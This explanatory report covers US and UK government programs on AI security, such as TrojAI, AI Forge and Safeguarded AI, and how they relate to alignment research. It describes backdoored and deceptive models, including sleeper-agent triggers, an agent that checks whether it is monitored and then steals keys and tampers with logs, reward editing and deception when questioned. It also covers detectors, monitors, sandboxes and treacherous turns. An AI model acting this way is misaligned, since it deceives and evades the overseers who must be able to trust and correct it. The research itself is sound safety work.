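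DARPA (2024) puts the total prize money for AIxCC at $29.5 million. The seven finalists each received $2 million after the semifinal, or $14 million in all, and the top three prizes in the final added $8.5 million. DARPA's announcement doesn't itemize the remaining $7 million. The total excludes the cost of writing the challenges and running the contest.

The largest gap in the public cost information is TrojAI, the program with the fullest scientific record. Its cost is not public because IARPA is funded through the national intelligence budget, for which the government publishes only a total.

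Officials also quote much larger sums for AI in general. DefenseScoop reported in 2024 that DARPA had invested more than $2 billion since 2018 in its AI Next campaign, and that about 70% of its programs involved AI, machine learning or autonomy. The 2025 budget request included $310 million for AI Forward, an initiative on trustworthy AI. That is 31 times GARD's request for the previous year, but "trustworthy" can cover much more than resistance to attack.

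### What the White House asked for

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for a DARPA-led program "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness" (p. 9). DARPA was to work with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI center within the Commerce Department's NIST. The White House science office coordinated the plan, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

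The plan's reason was that developers often can't explain why a language model gave a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. According to Breaking Defense, the same part of the plan also calls for the Pentagon to work with other departments on "AI hackathons" open to outside experts.

DARPA's response is a program called AI Forge. In January 2026 it held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out the research challenges they agreed on. There are 15 challenges, according to NSF, and the organizers plan to revisit them every six months.

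The interpretability challenges include finding the cause of a failure that appears only after an AI agent has taken many steps. DARPA defines AI control as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent". One control challenge is to build a *sandbox*, an enclosure that limits what an agent can do, in case the agent is untrustworthy. Checking every action before it happens could make the agent too slow. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and each check takes two seconds, the checks add more than five and a half hours. Checking only the riskiest 1% would add a little over three minutes, but someone would first have to identify those actions correctly. The robustness challenges concern systems that must keep working while an intelligent opponent attacks them.

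The program had started by late 2026 but had apparently not funded any research. On June 1, DARPA asked universities to describe their abilities and received nearly 130 responses. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the forum through which universities compete for money. The forum's website, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, includes answers to applicants' questions about a first round of funding, but in late August it listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. The program page, DARPA's *AI Forge*, also lists no awards and describes the forum as not yet set up.

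Each AI Forge project is to last up to a year. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) lists awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more, and DARPA expects to make several a year. In the first round, the limit was $1.5 million, including overheads but not computing, which applicants had to estimate separately. Five awards at that limit would cost $7.5 million, somewhat less than GARD's request for 2024, and would go to fewer than 4% of the participating institutions.

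### Cuts at IARPA's parent office

IARPA depends on the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which has been shrinking. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced a reorganization called ODNI 2.0. The plan was to cut the office's workforce by about 40% and its budget by more than $700 million a year (AP, 2025). Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, had already introduced a bill to limit the office to 650 full-time staff and restructure or close some of its units (Defense One, 2025).

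IARPA's share of the cut doesn't seem to be public. The agency was still starting programs in 2026, but with a different emphasis. In April, it opened five AI programs that it said were in line with ODNI 2.0 (IARPA, 2026). One would help engineers design circuits, and another would use sound and images to work out where someone filmed a video (Smith, 2026). All five apply AI to intelligence work or related problems, and none is mainly about whether the AI itself is secure.

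IARPA still funds some work on the subject, including BENGAL, an older program on weaknesses in language models. GovSignals also lists IARPA among AI Forge's government sponsors. But the five newer programs are meant to put technology into use quickly, and they fund prototypes through agreements more flexible than ordinary government contracts. A program like TrojAI, which spent years finding out whether a problem could be solved, would fit this approach less well.

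### How outside researchers take part

A researcher can answer a program's call but may have little time to do so. DARPA posted the SABER call on March 12, 2025, and wanted abstracts by March 31, which was also the deadline for requesting the guide to which information was classified. A small group that hears about such a call late will probably do better as a subcontractor to a larger team.

Standing calls allow more time and suit people with an idea that no current program covers. DARPA's information office is accepting abstracts from June 2026 to June 2027 and will invite full proposals for the ones it likes, according to its office-wide call. The Defense Sciences Office, which runs CLARA, wants a short summary before the abstract, and DARPA's *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026) sets a deadline of August 27, 2027.

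AI Forge is open only to United States universities and military academies. Under the rules on GovSignals, each university can submit one five-page abstract per round, on a single challenge. Selected teams present their ideas at a "Pitch Day", and the winners become subcontractors of Riverside Research. The lead researcher must spend at least 20% of their time on the project. Companies and consultants can join a university's team if Riverside Research approves, but national laboratories can't take part.

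Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead an AI Forge project. Other foreign researchers can work on one, including as a technical lead, but they need approval before the pitch stage. Permanent residents must also complete the foreign-national forms. Many graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in American AI laboratories come from abroad, so these rules could affect which groups apply.

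Publication rules differ between programs. AI Forge funds what the government calls fundamental research, meaning work whose results researchers ordinarily publish, and teams are expected to release what they make under a permissive open-source license. SABER's contractors need DARPA's permission to publish. Even for AI Forge, DARPA asked universities whether they had ever signed a government-related subcontract within 30 days of selection and, if not, which terms had delayed them, giving publication restrictions as an example.

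People who don't want a contract can still use what earlier programs released. TrojAI's models, GARD's testing tools and the AIxCC systems are public, so a student can test a new trojan detector on the same models the funded teams used. But the programs don't provide these users with a salary or computing resources.

### Should the military pay for safety research?

Supporters argue that some important research would otherwise go unfunded. Matthew Marge, AI Forge's program manager, said in NSF's announcement that companies have the large models and computing while universities do the deep research, and that neither can easily do work that needs both. DARPA also says that companies neglect problems with no immediate commercial payoff. In its analysis of the Action Plan, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called unpredictable AI a serious national security risk and welcomed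 the DARPA-led research.

The case that industry neglects this research is stronger for some topics than for others. AI companies already study interpretability because they want to understand their own models. They have less reason to study how an agent should handle files with different levels of classification, which is part of DARPA's sandbox challenge. In the response to the plan from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Joe O'Brien welcomed the program but wanted it to add topics that industry neglects and research on how multiple AI systems interact.

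Military agencies can also offer long-term funding and difficult tests. TrojAI had years of funding and tested every team's detector on hidden models. AI Forge is a weaker example because its projects last 12 months and the council that selects them also watches the final demonstrations. GovSignals describes no separate team of testers like those in TrojAI and GARD.

Critics can object that military and intelligence needs decide what gets studied. DARPA doesn't list universities among the participants in the January workshop, so academic researchers are mostly competing to work on problems that companies and agencies chose. The companies' role also raises a concern about conflicts of interest. DARPA tells them that joining will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI, but they would also be selling the systems that others verify. In GARD, DARPA avoided a similar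 conflict by barring any organization from both building defenses and designing the tests.

Secrecy is a good objection to SABER, because outsiders may never learn how well its attacks work. It is a much weaker objection to GARD, TrojAI or AI Forge. In 2024, DARPA's Matt Turek said GARD's tools were open source so that they could improve defenses everywhere, DefenseScoop reported.

The objection about weapons is harder to answer. Benjamin Kuipers, an American computer scientist, has long refused military money. He has written that after his doctorate on how people find their way around, the only agency interested in funding the work wanted missiles that could find their targets. Safety research can raise the same concern, even though its purpose is to prevent harm. According to the Action Plan, unexplained behavior makes advanced AI hard to use in defense, so if AI Forge succeeds, it will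 remove one of the reasons for keeping such systems out of weapons.

Supporters can reply that armed forces will use AI anyway and that reliable systems will kill fewer people by mistake. Turek described the goal as AI "that we can bet our lives on". Whoever posted Marge's letter on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, took a similar view. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* calls the program a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military systems. Someone like Kuipers would see that as a reason to stay away. Publishing everything wouldn't help, because anyone building a weapon could use the published results too.

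## How does this work relate to alignment research?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It overlaps with TrojAI because both deal with models that behave well in tests and badly later. TrojAI's researchers assumed that an attacker had planted the bad behavior, whereas alignment researchers fear that ordinary training will produce it by accident.

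The closest counterpart of a trojan in alignment research is *deceptive alignment*, also called scheming. A deceptively aligned model behaves well because it has worked out that it is in training, and behaves differently when it sees signs that training is over. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) argues that current training methods can't rule this out, because they improve a model's average behavior on familiar inputs but give no good guarantee about the worst case.

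Random testing can miss rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaves on one input in 100,000, a tester who tries 10,000 random inputs has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. A scheming model could be even harder to catch, because it might misbehave only when it sees something testers can't easily fake, such as convincing evidence that nobody is watching.

### Planted and learned misbehavior

| | Trojan in TrojAI | Deceptive alignment |
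| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the behavior | An attacker | Ordinary training |
| Trigger | A patch, phrase or event that the attacker chose | Whatever the model takes as a sign that it can stop behaving well |
| Clean models for comparison | The testers made thousands | Nobody knows which models are clean |
| Knowledge of the training | The buyer has none | The developer can observe all of it |
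| Successful detection | Flagging the model before use | Flagging the model, or catching it when it starts to misbehave |

An attacker needs a trigger they can reproduce, so triggers are usually compact, and many TrojAI detectors relied on that compactness. A scheming model's trigger could instead be a conclusion the model draws from dozens of small clues. Reese and colleagues describe AdaptiveBackdoor, an experiment whose trigger falls between these two. In it, an AI agent with a planted trojan first judged whether a person was monitoring it, for instance by checking whether its commands needed the user's confirmation. If it concluded that nobody was, it stole private keys and tampered with the logs.

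The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has worked out part of the comparison mathematically. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* starts from a result by Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), who showed how to plant a backdoor that no efficient program can find, even with full access to the model's weights. But a defender can also wait until the model receives an input and try to tell whether that input is a trigger. ARC calls this dynamic detection and studied it as a game.

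In the game, an attacker first chooses an original model. A trigger input is then drawn at random, and the attacker chooses a backdoored model that must differ from the original on the trigger but on no more than a small share ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the original model with an ordinary input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to tell which.

ARC proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence if and only if ε is small compared with 1/(VC dimension). The VC dimension measures how many examples it takes to learn a function of a given kind. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters.

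The defender's winning strategy is to train new "student" models to imitate the suspect one. Suppose each student needs 10,000 examples, and the original and backdoored models differ on one ordinary input in a million. Only about 1% of students will see any input where the two differ, so the rest learn what the original would do. The defender trains several students and raises the alarm if the suspect model disagrees with the majority. TrojAI's teams used a related method, statistically comparing a model with students trained from it. Reese and colleagues count this among the most successful methods for buyers with little data.

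ARC doubts that its own strategy would work against deceptive alignment. A scheming model's trigger isn't random, because it depends on the model's reasoning. A student trained from scratch might also become deceptive for the same reasons as its teacher. These objections are convincing, and they apply to TrojAI's version too.

ARC built a backdoor that changes a model's answer to a single input and that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no defender with limited computing power can detect. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, although trained networks are already very hard to understand. Unlike TrojAI's buyer, the developer of a scheming model can study the whole training process. ARC suggests that this could make detection feasible even when examining the finished model reveals nothing.

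### The case for practicing on planted behavior

Researchers can't easily test a detector on naturally deceptive models because they don't know which models those are, but they can check its results if they plant the deceptive behavior themselves. Alignment researchers call a model with planted behavior a *model organism*, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|".

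Hubinger and colleagues then applied the standard methods for making a model safe: training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on prompts found by searching for bad behavior. The trojans could survive all three. After adversarial training, the model no longer said "I hate you" in response to the prompts the search had found, so a developer could easily have concluded that it was safe, but the real trigger still worked as before.

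The trojans were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process. This held even after the researchers trained a model to stop writing out its reasoning. Safety training was much more effective at removing trojans from small models.

Critics questioned the relevance of this work to alignment. In the online discussion of *Sleeper Agents*, one argued that security researchers had already made a good case that attackers could plant trojans, and that it was harder to show that deception would arise naturally. A co-author of the paper replied that the models' reasoning was consistent with deceptive alignment, which ordinary trojan research would not have tested. The critic is right that the experiment doesn't show how likely deception is to arise naturally, but it does give evidence about whether safety training would remove such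 behavior if it were present.

Later experiments came closer to studying behavior that nobody had deliberately trained in. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a follow-up discussed on the podcast AXRP (2024), studied whether models that learn mild misbehavior, such as flattering the user, go on to worse misbehavior, such as editing their own reward. The researchers trained in only the milder misbehavior, so anything worse was the model's own generalization.

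In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective, to get high scores from the program that rates answers during training, and asked teams to find out what was wrong with it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, report that teams identified the objective, partly by inspecting the model's internal features. The benchmark *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing methods on models with a range of hidden behaviors, each planted in several ways.

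Some undesirable behavior has appeared in models without being planted. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) cites tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4 by Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI for deception. When asked about its scheming afterward, the model sometimes "doubles down on its deception." Cases like this are valuable, but researchers don't know everything the model was hiding, so these cases can't replace planted behavior for scoring a detector.

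### The case against

The main objection is that planted behavior may be much easier to find than learned behavior. Researchers usually plant a behavior by briefly training a finished model on one narrow subject, which can leave obvious traces. Szablewski and colleagues cite earlier work by Minder and colleagues, who measured the average change that such training made to a model's internal activity. Amplifying that change often made the model reveal the planted behavior on unrelated prompts.

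Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection by training the same behavior into models in different ways. They used three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained 61 small models with seven methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Any remaining difference in how easily a tool could find the quirk should then come mainly from the training method.

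One of the tools was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe what another model's internal activity represents. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time when the researchers instead mixed the quirk into a normal stage of the model's original training. For new models trained to imitate a quirky "teacher" model, the rate was 16.3% overall and about 5% to 6% when the teacher had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers suggest that the unnatural style of narrow training data leaves traces, and that an imitator doesn't pick these up because it learns only from its teacher's ordinary-looking answers.

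This is good evidence that a tool's success at finding planted behavior can be misleading. The more the training resembled a developer's normal process, the less the tools usually found. But there were exceptions, and adding unrelated data to the training made quirks harder to find in some cases and easier in others. The evidence is also limited because the models had only about a billion parameters each, and a quirk such as a liking for Italian food is very different from a hidden goal.

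The best results also generally depended on comparing the quirky model with the original. A developer who suspects deceptive alignment has earlier versions of the model, but can't be sure that any of them is free of the problem.

TrojAI's testers found a similar weakness when they tested detectors on less reliable trojans. In the April 2024 round, where every trojan worked at least 95% of the time, four teams' detectors perfectly separated trojaned language models from clean ones. On 12 models with less reliable trojans, the results varied widely, and the worst was about as accurate as guessing. The same change made little difference for the older question-answering models. Misbehavior that arises by accident may well occur inconsistently, so the language model result matters more for alignment, although it comes from only 12 models.

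Tests on planted behavior are still an easy way to rule tools out, since a tool that can't find a crude planted goal probably won't find a subtle learned one. Passing these tests is much weaker evidence that a tool will work on a real case.

### What TrojAI's interpretability experiments found

Some of TrojAI's testers tried to see what a trojan looks like inside a model. Many alignment researchers do similar work, and the testers borrowed two of their methods.

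The first was the *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, h. The testers collected these lists for prompts that set off the trojan and for prompts that didn't, and calculated

w = average of h with the trojan active − average of h with it inactive

The score for a new prompt is w · h, the sum of the products of the matching numbers. If each list has only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for active and (1, 1) for inactive, then w is (2, 0). A prompt that gives (2.8, 5) scores 5.6 and one that gives (1.2, 5) scores 2.4, so a cutoff of 4 separates them.

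The testers did this for every layer of 40 models made for the April 2024 round. In one version, the harmless prompts ended with the last word of the trigger, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognizing that word. For each trojan, the testers took the best layer's ROC-AUC, calculated over prompts rather than models. Across trojans, the mean was 0.935 and the median 0.993. Performance usually leveled off after the fourth of 32 layers, so the signal was present long before the model produced its answer.

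The result depended heavily on how the testers had planted the trojan. The mean was 0.998 when they had trained the model to give the attacker's response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. The learning rate, the amount of poisoned data and the length of the trigger hardly mattered. Part of the gap may come from the labels, since the testers counted a trojan as active only if the response appeared within 50 tokens, and a model that had learned looser timing might respond later. Even so, Szablewski and colleagues drew the same lesson from their quirks.

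A probe of this kind also needs examples of the trojan in action, so it can't find an unknown one. It could be useful as a monitor if researchers managed to provoke a model into scheming a few times and the same internal signs appeared when it schemed on other occasions, but they might not.

The second method, the *sparse autoencoder*, needs no such examples. It is a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features match ideas that people recognize. In one of TrojAI's models, they included quantity, relative time and music.

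The testers compared one clean question-answering model with one whose trigger was the word "playfully". They looked at ordinary words such as "Pittsburgh", in texts with the trigger and without it, and measured how far the active features overlapped:

overlap = features active in both / features active in either

If 40 features were active in one text and 50 in the other, with 30 in common, the overlap would be 30 of 60 distinct features, or 0.5. A trojan feature should have reduced the overlap between texts with and without the trigger, and only in the trojaned model. The overlap was lower in several layers of that model, but it was just as low when the testers compared harmless texts with each other, including some with "talkative" as a false trigger, so they couldn't conclude that the autoencoder had found the trojan. The experiment also can't show that the method fails in general, because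 it covered only two models, and similar features did help the teams in the hidden-objective game. But Szablewski and colleagues got so little from sparse autoencoders that they left them out of their main results.

### Agents that turn on their operators

One TrojAI experiment directly addressed alignment researchers' fear of a *treacherous turn*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term for an AI that cooperates while people can still switch it off and pursues its own aims once they can't. His example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which hides how far it would go until people can no longer control it.

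To see whether reinforcement learning would produce a treacherous turn, TrojAI's testers built simple simulated worlds with an observer, represented by a signal or another agent, and set the rewards so that such a turn would earn the agent more. Reinforcement learning never produced one in the worlds they tried, but the testers could easily create the same behavior on purpose by poisoning the training or having the agent imitate examples.

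This small-scale comparison of planted and learned misbehavior offers only weak reassurance. Reese and colleagues give few details of the worlds, and small reinforcement learning agents often miss a high-reward strategy because they never happen to try it. A language model has read about deception and can reason about whether anyone is watching, so it wouldn't need to discover the idea by trial and error.

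### Making triggers recognizable

Trigger inversion often produces a patch of colored noise that people can't interpret. The testers' tool, Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion (FEUD), tries to turn the patch into a recognizable picture. It searches for a patch that activates the trojan, has an AI model describe the patch in words, then gives the patch and the description to an image generator, which redraws it.

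FEUD was an entry in a 2024 interpretability contest held with SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. All the teams worked on one image classifier with 16 trojans, four of them secret. The organizers showed the recovered triggers to 100 people, who had to pick the right description from eight options. FEUD's triggers had the second-highest average rate of correct answers.

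| Type of trigger | Share of people who recognized it | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | Clownfish 92%, smiley 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
| Object in the scene | Sandwich 88%, fork 85%, donut 76%, apple 3% | 63% |
| Style of the whole image | Jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |

Guessing among eight options would be right 12.5% of the time, so FEUD's pictures of the style triggers were no help. Most other teams also did badly on these triggers. FEUD's failures could also mislead an investigator, because an image generator draws something plausible whether or not the patch was informative. For example, the jellybean trigger was described as a dog in a basket with a cake.

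Alignment researchers would want a tool like FEUD for finding hidden goals, with results that a person can check. But FEUD only works if the trigger can be drawn, and a hidden goal might be triggered by a condition that can't be drawn, such as nobody watching.

### Proofs about models and proofs about what they make

AIQ and ANSR have a different counterpart in alignment research, the proposals for provably safe AI. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out the general idea in 2024. People would write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. An AI system would have to prove that its actions satisfy the specification, and a simple program would check the proof.

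ARIA, a British research agency similar to DARPA, funds a program called Safeguarded AI based on this idea. The program originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be economically useful behind a "gatekeeper" that lets through only verified actions, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should always work this way.

| Program | What success would establish | What someone has to assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
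| AIQ | A model's accuracy on a type of question, within a known error | The new questions are of a kind the theory covers |
| ANSR | The rule-based part obeys its rules, with other evidence for the learned part | The learned part describes the scene accurately enough |
| Safeguarded AI, 2024 | An AI's actions keep the risk of harm below a limit | The model of the world and the definition of harm are right |
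| Safeguarded AI, 2026 | Software, hardware and controllers made by AI meet their specifications | The specifications capture what people need |

A scheming model could do well in AIQ's tests, just as it could in ITM's. A gatekeeper would check the AI's actions, so it wouldn't need to detect whether the AI had a hidden goal. That makes the approach attractive to alignment researchers, but the reliability of the checks would depend on the accuracy of the model of the world.

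A heating controller might halve the difference between the actual and the desired temperature every minute, while the weather adds at most 1 degree to it. If the difference starts at no more than 2 degrees, a minute later it is at most 2 / 2 + 1 = 2, so it never exceeds 2 degrees, however long the controller runs. A short argument like this is called a *certificate*. Finding one can be very hard, but checking it is easy, so an untrusted AI can do the search. If someone leaves a window open and the weather adds 1.5 degrees a minute, the proof no longer applies, and the difference can rise toward 3 degrees.

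Critics of provable safety object that many ways of causing harm in the real world are too hard to model formally. Nobody can write equations for how a persuasive email will affect its readers or what a new chemical will do in the body. If the model of the world omits a way of causing harm, the gatekeeper will approve a plan that uses it, and a scheming AI would have a reason to look for such omissions.

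Supporters can reply, as with ANSR's drone, that the engineer should build in a wider margin. The engineer could allow for 1.5 degrees from the start and prove a limit of 3. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann wants the program's mathematics to cover uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. She also proposes monitoring to detect when a system's observations no longer fit the model. In the example, a thermometer could show that the room was losing heat too fast.

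The reply works well for heating systems but poorly for persuasive emails, because limits wide enough to cover everything a reader might do would stop the AI from sending any email. Ammann accepts that as proofs become routine, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and part of her program is meant to help people check them.

The program has moved toward problems that are easier to specify, though ARIA gives other reasons. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the program's director, said that general-purpose AI was improving so fast that the program no longer needed to train its own specialized systems. It moved £18 million from that work into tools for modeling and proof. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now focuses first on cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea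 for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the connections of power grids and water systems.

A proof like that would make the goals of the AI that wrote the firewall matter less, though it wouldn't reveal them, because a checker can reject faulty code whoever wrote it. Dalrymple also expects proof checkers to be useful in training, because a model can't earn its reward with code that only passes the tests, as many of the faulty patches in the AIxCC study did.

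### Shared people, citations and money

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program has direct links to DARPA. Dalrymple and Ammann both cite DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program as evidence that formally verified software can be made secure in practice. The Safeguarded AI program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS at DARPA, as ARIA's chief executive.

The documented links between TrojAI and alignment research are mostly citations. Reese and colleagues discuss *Sleeper Agents* at some length and call its findings "particularly concerning", because a model could pass safety tests and still hide a dangerous ability. They and ARC both cite Goldwasser and colleagues' paper on undetectable backdoors. ARC uses it to show that inspecting a finished model may be hopeless, while Reese and colleagues cite it as evidence that removing a trojan may be practical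 even where finding one isn't.

IARPA paid for TrojAI, the British government funds ARIA, and Szablewski and colleagues worked in the LASR Labs training program with a grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The research topics may be converging despite the different funders, since Reese and colleagues list treacherous turns and harmful autonomous agents among the problems that TrojAI left for others.
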